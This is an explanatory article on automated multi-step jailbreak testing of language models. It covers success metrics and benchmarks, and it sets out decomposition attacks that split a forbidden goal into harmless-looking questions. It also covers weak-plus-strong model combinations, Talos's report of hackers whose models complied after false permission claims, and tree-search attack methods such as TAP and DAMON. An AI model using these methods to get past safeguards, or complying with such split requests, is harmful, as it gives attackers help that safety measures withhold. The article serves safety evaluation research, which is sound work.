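# Automated multi-step jailbreak tests: query decomposition, tree search and attacker adaptation

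## What an automated jailbreak test consists of

An automated jailbreak test measures how well a language model's safeguards work when a program, rather than a person, tries to get past them. Companies that offer language models to the public want them to answer most questions but withhold help with a few things, such as breaking into a stranger's computer. The test goes through a list of such forbidden objectives and counts how many the model fulfills.

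### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the reasons for testing

Developers protect a model in layers. Safety training is a late stage of training that steers the model towards acceptable answers and away from harmful ones. Its visible result is the refusal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes models that identify a request as harmful and decline to carry it out. Guardrails operate outside the model. Most are classifiers, programs that read the user's message or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. Every classifier makes mistakes, so the developer has to choose between blocking more innocent requests and missing more harmful ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave its classifiers a wider "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so they block more innocent requests but Anthropic can be more confident that they catch the harmful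 ones.

A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines it as a prompt designed to circumvent the model's refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. People disagree about the second part, harmful assistance. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that a hacker, Pliny the Liberator, said elaborate prompting had extracted sensitive information from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the hacker's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

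Developers run such tests to find and fix weaknesses before release. Human testers are good at this but slow, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a model will meet. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 data-centre chip on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests.

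Governments and independent researchers run their own tests because developers describe their safeguards in their own terms. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured the effort in dollars in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran the same automated attacks against four leading models. Finding an attack that worked in every risk area it tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It does not call those two models secure, because the result covers only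 the attacks it ran.

### Attacker, target and judge

The *target model* is the language model whose safeguards are being tested. The *attacker model* is a second language model that generates the test questions and chooses the next one at each step. The *judge*, a third model or a person, determines whether an output fulfils the forbidden objective.

The judge and a guardrail both check answers for harm, but *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of jailbreaks that run over several messages, strictly separates them. A guardrail is part of the product and can stop an answer from reaching the user. The judge only scores answers for the experiment. Testers also have to state which guardrails were switched on. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect it in production, so the figures describe one layer of the protection and are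 a poor guide to how often a customer would succeed.

Most of these tests assume *black-box access*, meaning the attacker can only send text and read the replies, as an ordinary customer does. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, the probabilities it assigns to words, its safety classifiers or its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the conversation begins). White-box methods use such internal signals, so an outsider can run them only on models whose inner workings are open to inspection.

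### The test as a loop

Zhang and colleagues write the test as a loop. Call the forbidden objective $x$ and the target model $M$. At turn $t$ the attacker model sends a question $q_t$, and the target returns an answer

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}).$$

The vertical bar means "given". $H_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier questions and answers, which the target reads along with the new question. The judge then issues a verdict $e_t$, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. A control rule uses the history and the verdict to choose whether to go on to a new question, retry the current one, restart from an earlier point, or stop. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or the attacker has used up its *query budget*, the number of messages, retries and restarts it is allowed.

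Suppose a household assistant manages a family's calendar. The family is planning a surprise party on Saturday 13 June and has told the assistant to keep the date secret. The objective $x$ is to learn that date, and the budget is five messages.

The attacker model first asks for the date directly. The assistant refuses, the judge records $e_1 = 0$, and the control rule moves on to a new question. The attacker model then asks which Saturdays in June are free for a dinner, and the assistant lists the 6th, the 20th and the 27th. The 13th is missing, but the family could be busy that day for some other reason, so the judge records $e_2 = 0$. The attacker model next asks whether the 13th might be free later in the evening. The assistant says no, because the party guests arrive at seven. The judge records $e_3 = 1$, and the test stops with two messages left.

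That last verdict depends on what the judge reads. The third answer mentions a party and an hour, but the date is in the question. A judge that scores the answer alone, which Zhang and colleagues write as $\mathcal{E}(r_t, x)$, could record a failure because the date is missing. A judge that scores the whole conversation, $\mathcal{E}(H_t, x)$, also reads the date.

### Attack success rate

The *attack success rate* is the share of forbidden objectives for which the judge declares success within the allowed budget:

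$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{objectives with } e_t = 1 \text{ at some turn } t \le N}{\text{all objectives tested}}$$

Here $N$ is the largest number of turns the attacker may use. Some judges give a graded score instead of a yes or no, and the tester then sets a threshold above which a score counts as a success.

A success rate means very little without the message budget, because the same attacker and target can produce different rates under different budgets. Suppose a tester has 40 secret dates and allows ten messages for each. If the judge declares success on 14 of them, the rate is 14/40, or 35%. If only six of those successes came within the first three messages, a tester who had allowed three messages would have reported 6/40, or 15%.

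The success rate also depends on what is counted. Mazeika and colleagues define it over test cases, the individual messages that a method produces for an objective. If a method writes five separate messages for each of the 40 dates, and two of the five work for each of the 14 dates it obtains, then 28 of 200 messages succeed, or 14%, although the method obtained 35% of the dates. OpenAI measures how often the model resists. Given a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$. With the same five attempts per date, the model would pass on 26 of 40 dates, or 65%.

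### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Two public collections of forbidden objectives recur in this research, and each comes with its own judge.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, designed to be ones that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit. They cover seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Of these behaviours, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background material and 110 come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every method did badly against at least one model, and vice versa. They also fixed the length of the answers that the judge reads, because they had found that this setting alone could change the success rates of earlier studies by up to 30%. Later researchers often use only part of the collection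 (Zhang and colleagues take 159 of the plain requests), so two success rates "on HarmBench" may be based on different sets of behaviours.

StrongREJECT is smaller. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 forbidden questions in six categories and checked that leading models refused all of them when asked plainly. The questions have factual answers that a person with internet access could write up within an hour, which makes the quality of a model's answer easy to grade. The judge applies the formula

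$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms are marks from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Imagine that the household assistant agrees to reveal the party date and then says only that it is some time in the summer. It has not refused. With the lowest mark for being specific (0) and a middling one for being convincing (0.5), its answer scores 0.25.

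Souly and colleagues chose this formula because many earlier studies had counted any answer without a refusal as a success. They paid five people to grade 1,361 answers. Compared with these grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while their own judge was off by about 0.01. HarmBench's judge did almost as well. Counting non-refusals overstates success partly because a jailbreak can make the answer worse. When Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreak methods to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, the methods that were best at overcoming refusals on other models tended to produce the worst answers.

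HarmBench and StrongREJECT define success differently. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the forbidden behaviour even when the result is wrong, such as a program that does not run, because it is meant to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. StrongREJECT measures how useful the answer would be to the person who wanted it. Judges do disagree about the same conversation, and no shared procedure settles these disagreements. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no single protocol that developers apply consistently across leading models.

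### Early history: from one reworded request to a conversation

The first methods that used one language model to attack another worked on a single message. In October 2023, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, by Chao, Robey and colleagues, introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker model wrote a version of the forbidden request, the target answered, and the judge scored the answer. After a failure, the attacker model received the message, the answer and the score, and tried a new wording. Only the attacker model had access to earlier attempts. In the notation above, the target computed $r_t = M(q_t)$ with no history, so each attempt had to succeed as a complete request.

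PAIR used at most 90 queries per objective, and its successes against Vicuna, an open model, took about ten on average. An older technique that searched for effective strings of characters took around 256,000 queries. PAIR's success rate on 100 objectives varied widely by target, from 88% against Vicuna to 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and 0% against Claude 2. These targets are now several generations old, so the percentages are only of historical interest. Two months after PAIR, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which arranges the candidate wordings in a search tree and prunes the weak ones.

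By 2024 some defences held attacks of this type to single-digit success rates. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human testers, who could send more than one message, attack four such defences, all built on one small Llama 3 model. Up to three testers independently tried each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, with 30 minutes each, and an attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and an automated judge both accepted it. The testers achieved a 70.4% success rate against one defence, CYGNET, whose developers had reported 0% under automated attack. Against the other three, their success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than those of six automated methods combined. About 92% of the successful attempts took more than one message.

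The study showed that a low success rate for automated single-message attacks had been poor evidence of safety. It could not show how much of the gap between the human and automated results came from conversation, because the testers both were human and could use many messages. Li, Han and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of rates. For CYGNET, they took the automated figures from its developers' paper instead of running the attacks themselves.

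Automated attackers can now also carry on a conversation with the target model. In 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat its predecessors. It separately tested the model with attackers that probe it, respond to its answers and change strategy over several turns.

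## Splitting one objective into several smaller questions

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden objective into sub-questions, has the target model answer them one at a time, and puts the answers together. No single message requests anything forbidden, so a model can refuse every direct request for the objective and still help the attacker reach it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that resistance to jailbreaks gives a false sense of safety.

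### Three conditions

Let $x$ be the forbidden objective, $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the sub-questions and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ the target model's answers. The sub-questions are a decomposition of $x$ if they meet three conditions:

1. Each sub-question is acceptable alone. Someone who saw only $q_i$ and $r_i$ would have no reason to block either.
2. The answers suffice together. There is a way of combining them, $C$, whose result the judge accepts: $\mathcal{E}(C(r_1, \dots, r_k), x) = 1$.
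3. The attacker, or a person or model working for the attacker, can carry out $C$.

Suppose an office is planning a surprise party for its manager on Thursday 18 June. The office assistant, a language model with access to the company's records, has been told to keep the date secret. The attacker model asks it three questions, each in a separate conversation.

| Question | Dates in June |
|---|---|
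| Which afternoons have a booking for the large meeting room? | 4, 9, 18, 24 |
| On which days does the caterer bring food for twenty or more? | 9, 18, 30 |
| On which days does nobody on the team have leave? | 2, 4, 18, 30 |

Employees ask questions like these every week, so each is acceptable on its own. Together, the answers are enough to identify the date, because only 18 June appears in all three lists, and combining them takes no skill. Any two lists would leave two possible dates.

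Small changes break the decomposition. If the attacker model asks when the manager's surprise cake arrives, that question is already about the party. If it doesn't ask about staff leave, both 9 and 18 June remain possible. If three employees ask one question each and don't share the answers, none of them can work out the date. The answers are also sufficient only if the party needs the room, the caterer and the whole team. For a party in a restaurant, the same lists could suggest the wrong day.

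The second condition is all or nothing, but an attacker usually learns by degrees. Glukhov and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call impermissible information leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after questioning the target. If the party could be on any of 22 working days, $p_{\text{before}}$ is 1/22. The room bookings raise the probability to 1/4, a leakage of 0.43 (with natural logarithms). Adding the catering dates raises the probability to 1/2 and the leakage to 1.20, and adding staff leave raises them to 1 and 3.09. Without the factor in front of the logarithm, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, although an attacker at 0.009 still knows almost nothing.

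In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built similar conditions into DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents (models that can operate software). They also required that a weak model without safety training be unable to do the whole task, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split it. To check that the sub-tasks were acceptable alone, they ran each one separately through three guard models, which classify harmful text. The guard models labelled about 97% of the sub-tasks harmless. A task has six sub-tasks on average, so if the other 3% were spread at random, about one task in six would contain a step that a guard model flags.

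A target model can be stricter than a guard model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, split harmful biology questions into harmless-looking parts. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. The questions were different from DecompBench's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that whether a part is "acceptable alone" has to be checked against the target in use.

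### Rewording and gradual escalation

PAIR and TAP reword a single request. Some later methods split up the text of the request, but Glukhov and colleagues class these methods with ordinary jailbreaks rather than with decomposition, because the target still receives the whole request and has to produce the forbidden answer.

Gradual escalation also ends with a forbidden answer. The conversation starts with something harmless, and each question goes a little further than the last. The household assistant revealed the party date this way.

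These methods differ in whether any single answer fulfils the objective in its context. Rewording and escalation need such an answer, which a filter on the model's output can catch. In the office example, the filter would receive only separate lists of room bookings, deliveries and days without leave.

Escalation also depends on the conversation history $H_{t-1}$, but sub-questions don't need it. The attacker can send each one in a new conversation, from another account or to another model, so that $r_i = M(q_i)$. A later sub-question may still build on an earlier answer, but only the attacker needs to remember that answer. An attacker can also mix the methods, for instance by rewording a sub-question that the target has refused.

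### Isolated secrets and ordinary questions

Some objectives can't be split into questions that avoid the secret. Suppose the manager's deputy has chosen the party date and written it in one protected note, but has not yet booked a room, ordered food or told the team. The attacker model could ask whether the party is in the first half of June and keep halving the range, finding the date among 22 days in at most five yes-or-no questions. But an assistant that protects the date properly would refuse all five because each is about the secret, and no other record in the office would help the attacker.

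*The Trojan Knowledge* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a model's knowledge is interconnected, so an attacker can reconstruct a restricted fact from related facts. This is reasonable for technical subjects, where a forbidden procedure depends on a lot of ordinary science or programming. It does not hold for a password or a date that exists only in one note, which limits how far results about decomposition carry over from one subject to another.

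The opposite difficulty arises when many innocent people ask the same sub-question. An employee who needs the large meeting room sends the same words as the attacker model, so the assistant cannot distinguish the two using that message alone. Refusing protects the date but leaves the employee without a room.

Glukhov and colleagues calculate this cost for a simple defence. The model answers a question with probability $t$ and otherwise returns an empty message. To keep the expected leakage from one question below a limit $\epsilon$, it uses

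$$t = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\text{largest expected leakage from one question}},\ 1\right).$$

If the largest leakage is four times the limit, $t$ is 1/4. The employee gets an answer one time in four, so the assistant's expected value to that employee also falls to a quarter. Other defences could do better than random silence. Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much innocent users can learn under any defence that bounds leakage in this way. These users can learn a lot only where what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know.

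### A weak model without restrictions and a strong safe model

Whoever writes the sub-questions and combines the answers has to know the objective, so a safety-trained model might refuse to do it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an attacker who avoids this problem by using two models. A weak model with few or no restrictions handles the parts that reveal the objective, while a strong, safety-trained model handles the parts that need skill without ever seeing the objective.

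In the office example, the weak model could be a small program on the attacker's computer, with no instructions about secrecy and no access to the company's records. It writes the three questions, the office assistant looks up the answers, and the program compares the lists.

Jones and colleagues describe the attacker as a function that takes the transcript so far and returns a model and a prompt. The attacker wins if some output meets a fixed criterion within $N$ rounds. If only one model is available, this is the ordinary test of a single target.

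Their largest experiment used 300 programming tasks, each of which called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. A human decided in advance which model would do which part. The strong models were three versions of Claude 3, and GPT-4 was the judge. In one baseline, the weak model received the whole task as a single request. In the other, it did all the parts of the split task itself.

| Weak model | Single request | All parts itself | With Claude 3 Opus |
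|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% alone because it refused nearly every request. The middle column is the control, which splits the task without bringing in a stronger model. This barely helped Llama 2 70B and made the two Mistral-family models worse, so the gains came from the strong model's work rather than from splitting alone. Those gains ranged from 4 percentage points for Llama 2 13B to 41 for Llama 2 70B, and Jones and colleagues highlight the Llama 2 70B pairing in their summary.

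In a second type of experiment, the weak model did the splitting by inventing three harmless tasks related to the forbidden one. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral succeeded 10.8% of the time alone and 21.5% with help from Claude 3 Opus. This method only loosely fits the second condition because the strong model's answers did not contain the solution. The weak model had to supply the rest, some of which it may have been able to produce without help.

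These models are now several generations old, and Jones and colleagues name the synthetic tasks and the GPT-4 judge as the study's main limitations. For one task, producing explicit images, they judged the results themselves without knowing which method had made each image. The combination again did better than either model alone, succeeding on 54% of one set of 100 image descriptions, compared with 12% and 1%.

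Brown and colleagues tried the two-model scheme on newer targets, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the weak partner. They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Splitting raised this to 45%, and to 51% when they trained the weak model to write better sub-questions. Refusals counted as wrong answers, which put GPT-5's direct score below what guessing would achieve, so the gain over guessing is smaller than the gain over 1.3%. Splitting also helped less on models that refuse less. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% correctly when asked directly and 79% to 82% with splitting.

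Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, removed the weak model so that nobody could attribute a success to a model without safety training. They used one safety-trained model to write the sub-questions, answer them and combine the answers. On 520 harmful requests, the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 9% to 95%. However, the model that combines the answers also reads the original request and writes the forbidden text, so an output filter on that model could stop the attack at the last step. In the two-model scheme, the last step happens on the attacker's own computer, where the strong model's developer has no filter.

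### Stronger target models give more useful answers

If the strong model supplies the skill, a split attack should succeed more often when the target is more capable. Jones and colleagues concluded that it does, but their evidence is weak. Llama 2 70B succeeded on 39.0% of the programming tasks when paired with the smallest Claude 3 model, 39.3% with the middle one and 42.7% with the largest, and each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

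*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested the idea more directly, using 600 harmful objectives, 50 from each of 12 subject areas. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, modified to remove its refusals, split each objective into five neutral questions. Each target model answered all 3,000 questions separately, in one to three sentences. The same Qwen model then combined the answers, with instructions to use nothing else. Only the target model changed between tests.

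Four other language models judged the results in pairs. Each judge received the objective and two texts labelled A and B, without the targets' names, and chose the text that gave more practical help. A target won a comparison if at least three of the four judges chose its text.

In both model families in the study, larger target models tended to give answers that were more useful once combined. The study tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion. Greater willingness to answer does not explain the Gemma result, because the largest Gemma model flatly refused 5.4% of the sub-questions and the smallest refused 1.9%.

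Refusals did matter in comparisons across model families. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11% of the sub-questions outright, more than any other target, and was less useful to the attacker than the larger Qwen and Gemma models. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright. In another 19% of its answers, it expressed reluctance or held something back but still gave useful information. The combining model could use those answers, and GPT-5.2 remained among the most useful targets.

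The judges often disagreed. For Qwen3-32B against GPT-5.2, at least three judges agreed on a winner for 485 of the 600 objectives, but all four agreed for only 123. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07 for that pair and between 0.34 and 0.43 for the Gemma comparisons. This much agreement is enough to support a trend within a family, but it is a poor basis for ranking the strongest targets.

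Liao and colleagues also had judges score each combined text separately, using the StrongREJECT formula. The average score was 0.85 out of 1 for texts built from the answers of the smallest Qwen model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 0.98 for texts built from GPT-5.2's answers. It would be surprising if such a small model supplied nearly all the expertise for 600 harmful objectives. The judges may have been generous, or the combining model may have used its own knowledge despite its instructions. Either way, the study supports a claim about which targets help more but gives little evidence of how much any of them helps.

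Liao and colleagues explain the trend with a theorem. Let $R_n$ be the probability that a target of size $n$ gives answers that combine into something forbidden. Let $R^*$ be the same probability for answers from an ideal model that reproduces the patterns in its training data perfectly. For $k$ sub-questions,

$$|R_n - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\,\Delta_n}{2}},$$

where $\Delta_n$ measures how far the target's answers still are from the ideal model's. Larger models usually have a smaller $\Delta_n$, so $R_n$ has less room to differ from $R^*$. If the training data contains the pieces of a forbidden procedure, $R^*$ is high and better models come to share that risk. If the pieces are nowhere in the data, as with an isolated secret, $R^*$ is 0 and the same inequality pushes the risk towards 0.

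The bound is loose. With five sub-questions, the right-hand side reaches 1 when $\Delta_n$ is 0.4, and the difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1 anyway. Since $\Delta_n$ adds up small errors over a whole answer, real models could easily exceed 0.4. The theorem gives a reason to expect the trend, but evidence for it has to come from experiments.

In one of those experiments, Liao and colleagues took 100 harmless how-to instructions from WikiHow, broke each into separate facts, and added only the facts to the training text of several small language models. Wider models assigned a higher probability to the complete instructions, which none of the models had seen. The improvement was larger than on a control set of other instructions, so Liao and colleagues attribute it to more than a general gain in predicting text.

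### Task splitting in real attackers' logs

Laboratory results do not show how often real attackers split a task. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from criminals and other hackers who had used AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, as Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

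Talos reports that "most of the time" these users simply told the model they had permission, and the model complied. One of the most common methods was to claim to own the equipment under attack. Other users said the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Talos lists splitting risky work across sessions and files as another effective method. Infosecurity Magazine gave splitting more prominence than Talos did, putting it first under the headline *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*.

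Talos gives no counts, so readers can't work out what share of the attacks involved splitting. The logs are also a skewed sample, because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. More careful attackers may split tasks more often, and a developer looking at one of their sessions might not recognise it as part of an attack.

Attackers in the logs did not usually split an objective, apparently because they had no need to. Splitting is unnecessary if an attacker can get help by claiming permission, or has an unrestricted model that is good enough for the whole job. Talos describes one hacker who gave up arguing with a model that refused, switched to an uncensored one and got the work done there.

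Hephaestus, the clearest case of splitting in the report, is a toolkit that ran break-ins from first reconnaissance to lasting access without human involvement. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles and wrote 15 numbered playbooks, each for one stage. No agent had the full objective. Talos found that the operators had compromised several victims, mainly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that the models had objected. It attributes this to the narrow tasks, since guardrails assess each request separately. But the operators had also kept the wording of their instructions neutral, and Talos had no run with undivided tasks for comparison, so it cannot tell from the logs how much of the models' compliance was due to splitting.

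## How tree search chooses among possible splits

An attacker model can usually split an objective into questions in many ways, and there is no way to know in advance which questions the target will answer. The attacker has to try some splits and use the results to choose how to use its remaining messages. Tree search is a family of methods for making that choice.

### Why choosing a split is a search problem

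Suppose the office assistant can look up ten kinds of record, such as room bookings, catering orders and staff leave. The attacker model plans to ask about three of them, one after another, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible sequences. Some of them identify the party date. Others fail because the assistant refuses a question or because its answers have nothing to do with the party. A budget of 30 messages is enough for ten complete sequences, or about 1.4% of the total.

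The attacker can do better than picking ten sequences at random because many sequences start the same way. If the assistant refuses an opening question about catering and would refuse it again, the attacker can drop all 72 sequences that begin with it. A search tree groups sequences by their shared opening steps, so one result can apply to the whole group. The tree starts from a *node* called the *root*, which represents the objective. Each *branch* leads from a node to one possible next step, and a node with nothing below it yet is a *leaf*. *Pruning* removes a node and everything below it.

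Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, describe such a search formally. They study audits, in which one model talks to another to bring out unwanted behaviour of any kind, but the description also fits jailbreak tests. The state $s$ is the conversation so far, the action $u$ is the next question, and the judge's score $r(s)$ is the reward. The value of a conversation is then

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_u \mathbb{E}\,[V(s')].$$

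Here $s'$ is the conversation after the target has replied, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the replies the target might give, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

Asking about room bookings reveals nothing about the party, so its immediate score is 0. If two more questions are certain to reveal the date, which scores 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the value after the first question is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A search that used only immediate scores would discard this question. But the exact value depends on every possible continuation, and no attacker can try them all, so every practical method estimates it.

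### What a node stands for

Tree search methods for jailbreak tests differ in what they search over. TAP, from *Tree of Attacks*, searches over wordings of a single request. *DAMON* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searches over partly answered conversations. CKA-Agent, which Wei and colleagues based on the premise that knowledge is interconnected, searches over pieces of knowledge it has obtained from the target.

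| Method | What a node holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | One wording of the whole request | A politer version of "When is the party?" |
| DAMON | The answered part of a conversation, and the questions still refused | The assistant has listed the room bookings but will not say which one is for the party |
| CKA-Agent | A question and its answer, with the path that led there | The large meeting room has bookings on 4, 9, 18 and 24 June |

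TAP is the simplest of the three. In each round, the attacker model writes several new versions of each wording still in the search. An evaluator model prunes versions that have drifted from the original request, such as one about the date of the summer picnic. TAP sends the rest to the target, the evaluator scores the answers, and only the highest-scoring wordings go on to the next round. PAIR corresponds to a single chain in this tree, with no branching or pruning.

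*Tree of Attacks* reports a test of the separate effects of branching and pruning, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target and 50 forbidden requests. The full method succeeded on 84% of the requests, with 22.5 queries on average. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though the testers repeated the chain 40 times and counted any success. That version sent more queries (33.1 on average), so the full method's advantage over it did not come from sending more queries. Without pruning, the method succeeded on 72% and sent 55.4 queries on average. The extra queries did not help because TAP keeps a limited number of wordings per round, and off-topic ones can push out all the others.

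DAMON and CKA-Agent both search a tree of possible splits. DAMON adds branches where the target refused a question, while CKA-Agent adds them where the target answered, using the answer to choose the next question. CKA-Agent follows the best-scoring question downwards until it has enough answers to combine or reaches a limit. If the combined result fails, it lowers the scores along that path and starts again from another leaf. Its developers report that it succeeds about 95% of the time.

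A node can also represent a general attack strategy instead of a specific message. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, arranges these strategies in a hierarchy.

### Monte Carlo tree search and its selection rule

DAMON uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method made famous by programs that play the board game Go. Such a program cannot examine every continuation of a game, so it plays many games to the end, partly at random, and keeps an average result for each move. It then uses these averages to steer towards promising moves.

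The difficulty is deciding how far to trust an average. A branch with a good score after many visits is a safe choice, but one with a mediocre score after two visits may simply have been unlucky. The usual rule, called UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), gives each branch a bonus for having few visits and then picks the branch with the highest total:

$$\text{score} + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_{\text{child}}}}$$

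$N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the node above the branch, and $N_{\text{child}}$ is the number of visits to the branch itself. The weight $w$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose the parent has eight visits. Split A has a score of 0.6 after six of them, and split B has 0.4 after two.

| Split | Score | Visits | Total with $w$ = 1.414 | Total with $w$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 1.43 | 0.72 |
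| B | 0.4 | 2 | 1.84 | 0.60 |

The natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08, and the square root of 2.08/2 is 1.02, so B's total with the larger weight is 0.4 + 1.414 × 1.02 = 1.84. The search chooses B with the larger weight and A with the smaller one. The two splits tie when $w$ is about 0.46.

A large bonus does not keep the search on a bad branch for long. If the next two visits to B both return 0.1, B's average falls to 0.25, and B now has four visits to its parent's ten. With $w$ still at 1.414, A's total is 1.48 and B's is 1.32, so the search goes back to A.

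### DAMON on the party example

DAMON repeats four steps: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. In the office example, the root holds one refused question, "When is the manager's surprise party?" The root starts with a score of 0 and one visit.

The first round needs no selection because the root is the only node. In the expansion step, the attacker model writes several splits of the refused question. DAMON splits questions in three general ways, so the candidates differ in kind as well as in wording. The simulation step sends each sequence of questions to the assistant, and the judge scores each finished conversation. Suppose the results are as follows.

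| Split | Questions answered | First question refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Which afternoons have a booking for the large meeting room? | Which of those bookings is for the party? | 0.3 |
| B | How many people are on the manager's team? | Has the team picked a day for the party? | 0.1 |
| C | How do offices usually celebrate a manager's birthday? How far ahead do people plan it? | None | 0.2 |

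DAMON cuts each conversation at the first refusal. The new node keeps the questions and answers before that point as its history, and lists the refused question and any later ones as still to be dealt with. Because the refused question is not in the history, the next attempt on this branch continues as if the attacker had never asked it.

Backpropagation passes each score up the tree. A parent node with score $E$ and $N$ visits takes the running average

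$$E \leftarrow \frac{E \cdot N + E_{\text{child}}}{N + 1}$$

and adds one to its visits. After the three splits, the root has a score of (0 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.15 and four visits.

In the second round, A and B have one visit each, so their bonuses are equal and A wins on its score. The attacker model splits A's refused question again. In one new version, the question is which of the bookings the manager does not know about. The assistant refuses, the judge gives 0.1, and A's average drops from 0.3 to 0.2. In another version, the first question is on which of those days the caterer brings food for twenty or more, and the assistant answers the 9th and the 18th. The second question is on which of these two days nobody has leave, and the assistant answers the 18th. The judge, which reads the whole conversation and has the true date, records a success, and the search ends.

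C scored higher than B but was not a candidate in the second round, because DAMON does not expand a node whose refused list is empty. Zhang and colleagues reason that if the target has answered every question and the objective is still unmet, the questions have drifted away from the objective, and splitting them further is unlikely to bring them closer to it. A refused question, by contrast, is often close to the objective and only needs to be asked less directly.

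This heuristic reduces the number of messages, but it can discard a branch that is nearly finished. For example, if a split asks only about room bookings and catering, the assistant answers both questions and two possible dates remain. A question about staff leave would identify the right one, but DAMON abandons the branch because it has no refused question to work on. CKA-Agent could continue from there because it builds new branches from answers.

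DAMON also adapts less than the word "dynamic" suggests. It stores its splits and reuses them against other targets, so a refused question leads to the same sub-questions for every target. The target's behaviour determines which questions DAMON splits and which branch it follows.

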